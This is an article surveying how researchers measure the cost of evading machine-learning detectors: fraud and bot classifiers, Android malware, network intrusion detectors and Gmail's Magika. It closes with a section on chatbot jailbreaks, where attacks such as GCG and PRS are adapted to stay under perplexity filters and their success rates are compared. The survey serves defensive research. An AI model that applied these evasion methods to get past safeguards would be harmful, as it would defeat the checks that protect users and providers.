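| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

This defence barely reduces accuracy in bot detection, so Kireev and colleagues saw no room for a better one and didn't test any. For card payments, it also worked better than training against an attacker with a $30 budget, which reduced accuracy too much. But it protects only against the changes on the defender's list. For example, the bot-detection model relies on attackers being unable to change the number of Twitter followers, although followers are also for sale.

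### A separate limit for each feature

Many fraud and spam detectors combine decision trees, which classify a row by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, gave each feature its own limits:

xⱼ − lⱼ ≤ xⱼ′ ≤ xⱼ + hⱼ

Here lⱼ and hⱼ are the largest permitted decrease and increase. They applied this to spammers who post links on Twitter that lead through a chain of servers to a malicious page. For each of 25 features, they rated the cost of an increase and of a decrease as negligible, low, medium or high. Using fewer domain names, for example, has a low cost because it only makes the campaign less flexible. Posting more tweets has a medium cost because it draws attention to the account. Putting the malicious page on more servers has a high cost because the spammer needs hosting companies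 that tolerate such pages.

The training algorithm evaluates each threshold as if the attacker will move rows across it wherever this does the most harm. If the threshold is 0.40 and a value can rise by 0.12 or fall by 0.03, any row between 0.28 and 0.43 could end up on either side. The algorithm searches for the threshold that works best under these worst-case moves.

Kireev and colleagues object that separate limits for each feature ignore the total cost, since an attacker can change every feature up to its limit. Chen and colleagues do use a total when they test their models. They measure each change as a share of the feature's range, multiply it by 1, 2 or 4 for negligible, low or medium cost, and forbid high-cost changes. The table shows the average total for the lowest-cost successful attack.

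| Limits used in training | Accuracy | Harmless posts flagged | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 |
| 3% for every feature | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 |
| 10% for every feature | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 |
| 12%, 6%, 3%, 0% by cost | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 |
| 9%, 6%, 3%, 3% by cost | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 |
| 32%, 16%, 8%, 0% by cost | 93.9% | 9.6% | 0.034 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that their best model makes evasion 10.6 times as expensive as ordinary training does. It also flags more than four times as many harmless posts. The model with a uniform 10% limit makes evasion even more expensive, but it flags 12% of harmless posts, which no social network would accept. The 9% model has the best balance and beats the model with a uniform 3% limit on every measure. Part of its advantage may come from a better training algorithm, because the models with uniform limits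 were trained with an older one.

The last row shows that allowing larger changes in training didn't reliably make evasion more expensive. The cost is not measured in money, but if evading the ordinary model cost a spammer one cent, evading the best one would cost about eleven cents.

### Honest applicants who also change their inputs

Strategic classification studies how people adapt to a classifier, whether or not they are dishonest. The paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that favours children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who find out can fill the attic with unread books.

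In their model, the school publishes its rule, and each family then decides whether to change its input. A rejected family gets −1 and an accepted one gets +1, so changing is worthwhile if

c(x, x′) < 2

Both sides know the cost function. If the cost is the price of the additional books, the school does best to raise its threshold by the most books a family would buy to get in. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth as much to a family as 200 books. The school should require 300. Families with more than 100 books will buy the rest, and the other families won't because a place isn't worth the price to them.

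The school now admits the right children, but each family may have bought up to 199 useless books. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that stricter thresholds of this kind help the institution but burden the people it judges. Kireev and colleagues don't count such costs, because in their model only the attacker changes inputs. That assumption makes sense for card fraud but less for loans, where honest applicants may also rearrange their finances to qualify.

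The efficient solution of Hardt and colleagues requires what they call a separable cost:

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x))

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out that, for any two inputs, changing one into the other must then be free in at least one direction. This is reasonable for books, which a family can give away, but not for phones or cards, where switching costs money both ways. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, even finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard.

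Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The cost of changing a review represented the spammer's lost revenue. Removing a link or a phone number had a coefficient of 1, while adding words had a coefficient of 0.1. They call these values "rather arbitrary".

### When the prices are wrong

Hardt and colleagues guessed their coefficients, so they also tested the method with errors in those coefficients. They changed the coefficients at random and added a term to the true cost that the method ignored. The method still classified the reviews better than a standard one, even when spammers made only small changes.

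Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, reached a much more pessimistic result. They prove that for any two different cost functions of the kind they study, there is a dataset on which a classifier can be perfect under the assumed costs but no better than chance under the true ones. They choose the dataset to make the error as harmful as possible, so the same error should usually do less harm on real data. But a defender who can't test the classifier before relying on it has no guarantee of that.

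Their solution is to prepare for a range of costs C:

choose f to minimise the largest error(f, c) over all c in C

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposes the same approach, with a range around the defender's best estimate. If a stolen card might cost anything from $5 to $40, the detector should work at every price in that range. When only fraudsters change their inputs, the worst case is always $5, because lower prices give them more options. This supports Kireev and colleagues' argument that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs.

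The argument fails when honest people have to change their inputs too. Suppose the school requires 300 books, but a place is worth only 100 books to a family. Families with 101 to 200 books, whose children the school wants, won't buy enough to get in. The school set the requirement too high because it underestimated the cost of books relative to the value of a place. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) considers groups with different costs and finds that a single published rule then leads to errors that the institution can't avoid. A lender that sets its threshold for the applicants who can most easily improve their figures will turn away reliable borrowers who can't improve theirs as easily.

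Even for card fraud, the lower bound on the cost of changing a feature has to be reasonably close to the true cost. Zero is the safest bound, but a defender who assumes a feature is free to change might as well ignore it, and ignoring all three changeable features in the card data reduced accuracy by seven percentage points.

### What a fake account costs

Price data are much better for fake accounts than for most of the other items on these lists. Most online platforms send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone number. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes for their customers and charge for each one. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the COTSI index, which tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

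The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for account verification in the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide, the average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

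The right lower bound on an attacker's cost depends on whether the attacker needs a local phone number. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most readers knowing where it came from, so an attacker can buy verifications wherever they are cheapest. WhatsApp and Telegram show the phone number, which reveals the country. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices in the countries that were voting rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. A defender who relied on last year's average could therefore underestimate the cost of an attack shortly before an election, though for a lower bound that is safer than overestimating it.

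The advertised price also doesn't account for failed attempts. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If both charged $0.26 for every attempt, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the less reliable vendor and at most $0.29 from the other. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, the index weights prices by the number of verifications on offer, so a large stock of cheap phone numbers that rarely work can lower the average.

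A verified account may still have no history, which a bot may need to look genuine. COTSI cites a report from 2022–23 in which €10 bought 10,000 likes, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, raising the average by one like per tweet would cost about 2.5 cents for an account with 25 tweets, which is close to the price that Kireev and colleagues use. It would cost about €1 for an account with 1,000 tweets, so a single price for this feature can't be right for both accounts.

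Attackers also have overheads that aren't part of the price of any one change. Antipov (2026), in *Скам как стартап по подписке*, reports that scammers can rent a complete cloud-based system for $3,000 a month. If a card fraudster paid that much and earned $125 from each successful payment, the first 24 payments each month would only cover the rent. A cost model that only adds up the prices of individual changes would leave out the rent and show a profit on each of those payments.

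Defenders can sometimes raise these prices instead of just estimating them. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* lets the defender choose the costs and the classifier together, with a penalty for moving the costs away from their current level. A platform can make fake accounts more expensive by rejecting virtual phone numbers, which are cheap to buy in bulk, so that vendors need physical SIM cards. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. The penalty for such rules includes the inconvenience to honest customers, who also have to show identification.

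## Malware and network traffic: changes that must keep the attack working

Kireev and colleagues could assign a separate cost to each change to a card payment because a fraudster can fake a phone without changing the email address. Malware authors can rarely change one feature alone. To make a program look harmless, they have to add, remove or rewrite code, which may alter dozens of the features a detector measures, and the program must still carry out the attack.

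A detector turns each program or stretch of network traffic into a list of numbers. Researchers call the set of all such lists the feature space, and the actual programs, packets and documents the problem space. An attack that works on the list may be impossible in practice, because no real object has those numbers. For example, a detector might record that a computer made 10 connections and sent 5,000 bytes, or 500 bytes per connection. An attacker editing the list could lower only the last number to 300, but no traffic would match the result. This problem hardly arises with an image file, because the attacker can set each pixel separately.

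### Four constraints on a working attack

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints for attacks on real objects. The available transformations are the changes the attacker can make, which might include adding code to a program but not deleting any. Preserved semantics means the object still does what the attacker needs. No method can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so attackers must rely on tests or on changes designed to preserve behaviour. Plausibility means the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Robustness to preprocessing means the changes survive whatever the defender does before running the detector, such as removing unused code.

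The table compares a typical attack on photographs with the attack on Android apps that Pierazzi and colleagues built.

| Constraint | Photograph | Android app |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Any pixel, in whole steps from 0 to 255 | Adding code from harmless apps |
| Preserved semantics | A limit on the norm | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | The same limit on the norm | The code comes from real apps, and the altered app installs and starts |
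| Robustness to preprocessing | Not considered | The changes survive the removal of redundant code |

For photographs, one number covers both meaning and appearance. The app needs a separate argument for each, and neither argument involves a distance. The attacker's problem becomes

choose changes T to minimise score(φ(T(z))), where T(z) meets all four constraints

Here z is the original program, φ converts a program into features, and a higher score means the detector rates the program as more likely to be malicious. The formula has no ε, so a program with a thousand new lines of code is as acceptable as one with ten, unless the extra code makes it look suspicious or stops it working.

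Code rarely changes one feature at a time. If x is the original list of features and δ is the change the attacker wants, the result is

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Pierazzi and colleagues use η for the side-effect features, which come from everything else the new code needs to be valid, such as other functions it calls. Suppose a detector adds up weights and flags any app that scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.0. The attacker finds a harmless-looking feature with a weight of −0.8, but the code that contains it also adds side-effect features worth +0.2, so the score falls only to 0.4. Another piece of code has a main feature worth −0.7 and side-effect features worth −0.4. It looks like the worse choice in feature space, but it lowers the score to −0.1, so the detector doesn't flag the app.

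Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the matching constraints. A feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can set each feature to any permitted value without changing the others. This condition roughly holds for image pixels but not for programs.

### Disguised Android apps

"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" tested its attack on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attacker had white-box access to two detectors, DREBIN and Sec-SVM. DREBIN records which components an app contains and adds up a weight for each. Sec-SVM is a version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. An automated tool added code from harmless apps to each malicious one until the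 detector classified it as harmless.

Every altered app that the tool produced evaded the detector. The tool failed on 10.5% to 26.7% of the apps it tried to alter, depending on the detector and on how confidently the attacker wanted to fool it. Pierazzi and colleagues leave these failures out of the success rate because they come from bugs in a research program. An attacker using the same program would hit the same bugs, so the success rate per attempted app is closer to 73–90%. The failures would hardly deter an attacker with many apps to choose from. Adding the code usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

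Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, which its designers had counted as protection. But the altered apps had similar general statistics to those that evaded DREBIN, and producing them remained practical. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort with a norm overestimates how robust Sec-SVM is. Even before any attack, Sec-SVM caught fewer of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test than DREBIN did (4,108 compared with 5,330).

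Another defence relies on this attacker only adding code. In a monotonic classifier, a new feature can raise the maliciousness score but never lower it, so harmless additions don't help the attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test on Windows malware in which such a classifier detected 13% less malware on average and raised many false alarms. They also suggest that an attacker could reverse the method and add a small piece of malicious code to a harmless app.

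### Network traffic and the 42 features an attacker controls

Intrusion detection systems look for attacks in the traffic between computers. Many group packets into flows, each covering one exchange between two machines, and classify each flow by measurements such as its duration and average packet size. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four such detectors on 82 features and let the attacker change 42 of them. Zaro chose these 42 on the basis that attackers control what their own machine sends and when, but not how the victim replies or how the network protocol frames the exchange.

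Zaro first takes the logarithm of each feature, so that doubling a small number counts as much as doubling a large one, and then divides by σ, the feature's standard deviation on that scale. With a budget of ε, the attacker can multiply or divide 1 + |x| by up to

exp(ε × σ)

The median factor across the 42 features is about 1.18 at ε = 0.05, 1.9 at 0.2 and 5 at 0.5. These factors correspond to a σ of about 3.2. If the packet count had that σ, a flow of 99 packets could grow to about 116, 189 or 494 under the three budgets. Zaro treats changes of up to ε = 0.2 as plausible for an attacker who controls packet sizes and sending speed, and uses 0.5 as a stress test.

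The table shows the lowest detection rate under any attack Zaro tried. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and the other two detectors are neural networks. Zaro set each detector to raise a false alarm on about 1% of harmless flows.

| Budget | Median factor | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.18 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
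| 0.2 | 1.9 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

The tree-based detectors withstood attacks at every budget, and an exact search confirmed that almost no permitted change would evade them. Zaro suspects, but hasn't verified, that these detectors rely on the victim's replies and other features that the attacker can't change. Whether the neural networks count as robust depends on whether a fivefold change is realistic, which the norm doesn't measure.

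A single ε also lets some features change much more than others. At ε = 0.2, a quarter of the features can change by a factor of more than 2.8, while another quarter are limited to a factor of less than 1.4. The features that can change most are the ones that vary most in the data, and these aren't necessarily the easiest to change.

Restricting the attacker to 42 features also does not guarantee that the altered traffic could exist. Zaro checked eight formulas that link the features, such as bytes per second equals bytes divided by duration. The share of altered flows that broke a formula, averaged over all eight, ranged from 74% to 93% depending on the attack and budget. When Zaro recalculated the linked features after every step, the detection rates barely changed, with the lowest rising from 18.7% to 20.7%. The inconsistencies had evidently not inflated the attacker's success in this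 case, although a flow that satisfies all eight formulas may still match no real sequence of packets.

An attacker may also do better by switching to a different kind of attack than by disguising a familiar one, and a budget measured from known attacks can't represent this option. Zaro retrained the detectors without one family of attacks, such as password guessing or port scanning, and tested them on that family. Average detection fell to 76% for random forest, 40% for XGBoost, 26% for the 1D-CNN and 23% for the FT-Transformer.

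### Whether an outsider could do it

The attack that produced the lowest neural-network figures changes one feature at a time and keeps each change that lowers the detector's score. With 42 features, two directions and two passes, it may need 168 scores to disguise one flow. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that an outsider can't see these scores, because the detector sends its alerts to the network's own staff. Outsiders also can't edit the list of features, and usually don't know which features are on it. They can edit their own packets, but the receiving computer discards packets with faulty headers, and a malicious request may stop working if its content changes.

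elShehaby and Matrawy reviewed research published since 2022 and found three approaches that avoid most of these obstacles. They see a catch in each. Padding packets with random bytes requires no knowledge of the detector but can make an attack easier to detect. An attacker can try to infer the detector's decisions from response times and processor load, but these signals are unreliable, and collecting them takes long enough to risk discovery. The third approach is to train a substitute model, and the study that did so gave its attacker half of the target's training data.

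They also tested attacks on detectors that change while the attacker prepares. Their attacker had white-box access for one day and used that knowledge against later versions. After one day's retraining, all three types of detector were back above 90% accuracy, even though the new training data contained no adversarial examples. This makes the attack harder for anyone who needs days to prepare, but the attacks tested did not account for retraining.

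Despite these objections, elShehaby and Matrawy use white-box access to the feature space as a deliberate worst case in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), though they again call such access highly unrealistic. Across about 2,200 configurations, attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features rose from 30 to 123. Part of this increase may come from the budget. If each feature can change by up to ε, an attacker with 123 features has about four times as much total change available as one with 30.

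In *PLAA*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present evidence that realistic evasion is possible. Their method builds each flow packet by packet, so its totals and averages always agree. They consider similarity to the original traffic nearly meaningless, so they instead list what each kind of attack has to keep. A flood needs a high sending rate, an attack that slowly ties up a server needs a low one, and password guessing needs both speed and particular content. On average, 92.78% of the attacks evaded detection.

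Their attacker doesn't know the detector's features or structure but receives feedback from it, which elShehaby and Matrawy say an outsider can't get. The two papers differ more on the attacker's access than on whether suitable packets exist. An attacker might get feedback in private by buying the same commercial product, which would add its price to the cost of the attack. But elShehaby and Matrawy point out that organisations set up the same product in different ways.

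### Thirteen bytes in an email attachment

White-box access was realistic in at least one case, because Google had publicly released Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, with the same parameters it used in Gmail. Gmail used Magika to help choose a malware scanner for each attachment. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for another kind of file, the attachment could go to a scanner that wasn't designed for PDFs. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an attacker could exploit this in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*.

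Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Changing five bytes fooled the model 90% of the time when the file didn't have to keep working. When the researchers changed only parts of the file that don't affect how it works, 13 bytes were enough to reach the same success rate across seven common formats. That is less than 1% of what Magika reads.

Nasr and colleagues count changed bytes but do not regard the count as the attacker's real cost. Altered malware only has to remain harmful, unlike an altered picture of a cat, which people must still recognise as a cat. A file with 100 altered bytes is not necessarily more conspicuous than one with ten. Nasr and colleagues still use the count because it shows how fragile a model is and lets researchers compare defences.

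A complete attack on Gmail required more than 13 bytes, because the file also had to get past signature checks and other file-type rules. With Google's permission, the researchers sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. It arrived, but without its usual file extension, so some computers might not open it. This single delivery proves that such a file could get through, but it is little evidence of how often the attack would have worked.

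As a defence, the researchers tried simply retraining a private copy of Magika. This reduced the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from about 90% to 35%, but an attacker could regain most of the lost success by training several substitute models and fooling all of them at once. The same method might work against an intrusion detector that is retrained every day. Adversarial training against ten changed bytes reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 reduced it to below 90%. Attackers who changed more bytes than the model was trained for succeeded nearly every time.

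The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the private model processes them. An attacker who had trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. Counting changed bytes, which rose from 13 to 50, greatly underestimates the extra effort, since the attacker previously needed one free download and now has to train hundreds of models. The defence adds less than a microsecond per file. It doesn't stop someone who obtains the private model or can make a very large number of queries, and changing many bytes at random still causes some errors.

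### Training on unrealistic attacks

Realistic attacks take a lot of computation to generate, which is a problem for defenders too, because adversarial training needs thousands of examples. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether unrealistic examples, which take less computation, give the same protection. They trained models on unrealistic examples and tested them against realistic attacks in three domains.

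The unrealistic text attack, DeepWordBug, misspells words, while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms. For botnets, which are networks of infected computers, projected gradient descent changed the traffic's features while ignoring network rules, and the realistic attack, FENCE, kept the features consistent. For Windows malware, the unrealistic attacks changed only the list of features. The realistic one, AIMED, altered the program files and ran them in an isolated environment to check that they still worked.

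The table shows models' accuracy on inputs altered by the realistic attack. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the directions in which the realistic and unrealistic attacks moved an input. For malware, the unrealistic attack shown is projected gradient descent.

| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack | Similarity of direction |
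|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 0.89 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% | – |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | 0.39 |

Training text models on misspellings gave them some protection, but much less than training on synonyms did. Extending the training from five rounds to 20 didn't close the gap. Training on TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, also protected against a second synonym attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues call DeepWordBug, which misspells words, unrealistic partly because a proofreading tool eliminated 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. The label "unrealistic" suits DeepWordBug better in phishing than in spam, and many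 of TextFooler's examples would fail the stricter limits of Morris and colleagues.

The most surprising result is that training botnet detectors on examples from projected gradient descent stopped FENCE completely, even though none of those examples obeyed the rules of network traffic. It also harmed ordinary performance less than training on FENCE, the realistic attack, did. On Virut, the score for separating botnet traffic from normal traffic, where 50 is guessing, was 80.0 after ordinary training, 78.8 after training on the unrealistic attack and 71.9 after training on the realistic one. The perfect results need some caution because they cover only botnet flows. The Rbot detector scored 63.5 on ordinary traffic, so it might catch every disguised flow partly by flagging a lot of harmless ones.

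For malware, training on unrealistic examples was almost useless, and increasing their number from 1,500 to 6,000 made no difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried an attack that obeyed all their rules for the features, such as keeping totals consistent. Training on examples from this attack left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. The rules evidently captured only a small part of what makes a program work.

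To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how the attacks move an input. Besides direction, they measured what they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = distance from x to x′ / distance from x to the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wants

In the malware test, projected gradient descent moved programs an average of 0.02 times the distance to the nearest correctly classified example, while AIMED moved them 42 times that distance. Projected gradient descent changed almost all of the 24,222 features, whereas AIMED mainly changed certain groups, including the functions that a program imports. For the Neris botnet, both attacks changed a count of bytes sent more than any other feature, so a model that learned to rely less on that count was protected against both.

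Direction and distance explain the failure on malware well, but not the difference between text and botnets. The directions of the realistic and unrealistic attacks are almost as similar on film reviews as on the Neris botnet, yet misspellings gave only about a third of the improvement that synonyms did, while the unrealistic botnet attack helped as much as the realistic one. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the weaker result on text to coverage, since TextFooler's examples reached regions that the misspelled ones did not. Similar directions may therefore be necessary for protection but not sufficient, though three domains are too few to establish a general rule. A defender can try a small batch of easily generated examples first, because adding more never helped in the text and malware tests.

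Training on feasible attacks can work very well when the defender knows what the attacker can do. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) studied a model from a commercial antivirus product that reads reports of what a program does when it runs. They treated keeping the program's functions as a hard limit and the amount of change as a soft one, since malware doesn't have to resemble its original. After several rounds of training on feasible changes, the attack success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. This protects only against changes the defender anticipated, as does ignoring the features of a card payment that an attacker can change.

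### Development, testing and a weaker attack

Feasibility constraints determine whether an attack can exist, not whether it is worth making. A fuller version of the attacker's utility might be

utility = r × gain − cost per use − development cost / number of uses

where r is the share of the attack's original effect that survives the disguise.

Computing time is the easiest of these costs to measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that AIMED takes an average of 45.3 seconds to generate one example, compared with 0.002 seconds for projected gradient descent. At those rates, 1,500 examples take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with projected gradient descent. The human work probably costs more. Someone has to design changes that keep a program working, and may need an expert to write down the rules of the domain. Working with malware also requires an isolated system, because a mistake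 could infect the attacker's own computer. None of these studies reports the hours or wages for this work.

Development costs matter less if the attacker can reuse the tool. If a tool costs $50,000 to build, the cost per disguised program falls from $5,000 for ten programs to $5 for 10,000. Pierazzi and colleagues consider "adversarial-malware as a service" a realistic threat because their method runs automatically on thousands of apps. A defender can shorten the tool's useful life, and so raise the cost of each use, by retraining the detector often.

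Testing adds work to every use of an attack. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that their altered apps installed and started, but not that every function still worked. Nasr and colleagues confirmed malicious behaviour only for the files in their demonstration. A researcher can stop there, but a criminal who sells malware might have to test it on several versions of an operating system and handle complaints when it fails.

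Most studies record only whether an attack still works, so the value of r is easy to overlook. Suppose 100 machines are just enough to flood a server. If each has to send packets 1.9 times more slowly to escape detection, which is the median factor at Zaro's budget of 0.2, the attacker needs 190 machines. Someone guessing passwords could keep the same number of machines but would need almost twice as long. For the PDF that reached a Gmail inbox without its extension, r depends on how many recipients can still open the file.

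## Chatbot safeguards: counting queries, computation and money

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime writes the whole prompt and is the only person who reads the answer. The prompt can be absurd or ten pages long if the answer is useful, because it doesn't have to resemble an original text or convince another person. Developers train their models to refuse to help with crimes, and many add filters that check prompts and answers. Researchers call a prompt that gets past these safeguards a jailbreak.

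An attacker who is allowed to write anything can also keep trying, so a success rate means little unless the study reports the effort involved. Studies have measured this effort in queries, computation, money and hours of expert work.

### How unlikely a prompt may look

One measure still limits the text itself. Some jailbreaks contain strings that nobody would ordinarily write, and a filter can reject them. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, based such a limit on how often one token (a word or part of a word) follows another. They counted pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. The chance that token w follows token v is

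P(w | v) = number of times w follows v / number of times v occurs

They also add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the data doesn't get a chance of zero. For a stretch of text with n pairs, the perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/Pₙ)^(1/n)

A text with two pairs, whose chances are 1/10 and 1/1,000, has a perplexity of 100, which makes it as surprising as a text in which every token had a 1 in 100 chance. Boreiko and colleagues limit the perplexity of eight-token stretches to 38,276, and 99.9% of ordinary text falls below that limit.

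Boreiko and colleagues tested five published attacks on ten models. Two of the attacks, PRS and GCG, tend to produce strange strings, while the other three aim for readable text. The filter stopped nearly all the original PRS and GCG prompts, which would make the readable attacks look best. The researchers then adapted every attack to stay within the limit.

| Attack | Average success, no limit | Average success, adapted to the limit |
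|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

Once the attacks are adapted to the limit, the ranking is the same as it was without one. Testing a new restriction on adversarial examples made without it greatly exaggerates the protection it provides, as with the ℓ1 attacks on photographs.

A stricter limit blocks more attacks but also rejects more ordinary text. On one older model, Llama2-7b, the adapted PRS succeeded 63% of the time, but roughly 25% at most when the limit let through only 95% of ordinary text. A service with a million ordinary messages a day would then reject about 50,000 of them instead of 1,000. The original filter also rejects ordinary text more often in some languages than in others. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 plain requests into other languages, it rejected 69% of them in Finnish,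 38% in French and 29% in German, compared with 0.3% in English. It rejected none in Chinese or Korean, so it may hardly restrict attackers who write in those languages.

Perplexity indicates what a filter would notice, but doesn't measure the resources an attacker uses. Boreiko and colleagues also tried a filter in which the target model calculates the perplexity. PRS succeeded just as often against this filter, 62% of the time in a smaller test, but needed 4.5 times as much computation. They think the filter gives a false sense of security, because a researcher with limited computing power might give up and declare the model safe. The extra computation is still a modest benefit for a defender.

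### Discounting slow successes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate within a fixed number of queries. If one model gives in at once and another only on the tenth try, both score 100% with a limit of ten. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a discount for slow successes:

score = max(0, S − c × (K/N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, K is the number of queries after the first, and N is the maximum value of K. With c set to 0.2, as they have it, a success on the first query scores 1, one halfway to the limit scores 0.95, and one at the limit scores 0.8. They discount later successes because every query gives the provider another chance to notice the attack.

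On the Zephyr model, the discount lowered GCG's success rate from 53% to 45% and PAIR's from 60% to 48%. A third attack, which uses a single query, stayed at 61%. PAIR's discounted score was exactly 0.8 times its plain success rate on all three models tested, because each run used all 20 of its permitted steps. The discount therefore didn't show which of PAIR's successes were hard to get.

Dividing by N also makes different attacks hard to compare. An attack that uses all of its 20 queries gets the same discount as one that uses all of its 250. If each query had a 1% chance of alerting the provider, the first attacker would be caught 18% of the time and the second 92%. GCG's steps also require access to the model's internals, so an attacker would normally run them on a private copy that no provider monitors. As with flagged uploads in image attacks, the defender's response to the queries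 matters more than their number.

### Counting operations

Computation gives a common unit for attacks that work very differently. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. For a model with N parameters that processes L tokens,

operations ≈ 2 × N × L

An answer of 250 tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes about 4 trillion operations. An attack's total includes the operations used by the target model, any model that writes the prompts, and a judge, a language model that decides whether each answer counts as harmful. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of successful attacks against the average computation used, and use the plot to find how much computation is needed for a 50% success rate.

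The table compares GCG, which needs white-box access, with an attack that uses ready-made templates. It shows computation in trillions of operations and success within ten steps.

| Target model | Templates: computation to reach 50% | Templates: success | GCG: computation to reach 50% | GCG: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, trained on example answers | 52 | 50% | not reached | 31% |
| Tulu 3, then trained on preferences | 41 | 67% | 521 | 52% |
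| Tulu 3, final version | 26 | 90% | 504 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8 | 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23 | 94% | 400 | 73% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 21 | 86% | not reached | 36% |
| Qwen3, with extra safety training | 25 | 83% | 189 | 67% |

Later training made Tulu 3 easier to break, and the extra safety training made Qwen3 more vulnerable to GCG. The success rates show both results without counting operations. Counting operations is more useful for measuring how much computation an attack needs, or how unevenly a model is protected. For the safety-trained Qwen3, the computation needed varied about fivefold between kinds of harmful request.

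Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that larger models resist GCG better, because attacking the larger Qwen2.5 took 20 times as much computation. Most of that increase reflects the model's size, since it has 14 times as many parameters and each GCG step therefore takes about 14 times as many operations. The fall in success from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance. An attacker can also avoid the extra computation by building prompts on a small model and using them on a larger one. Of the GCG prompts that Ehghaghi and colleagues built on the smallest Qwen2.5, 15% worked on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.

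The absolute figures are puzzling. By the formula, a judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens, about the average in these tests, needs 32 trillion operations to assess a single answer. That is more than the reported total for the template attack on five of the seven models in the table. Counting the judge's computation as the attacker's effort is also odd, since a person could read the answer instead.

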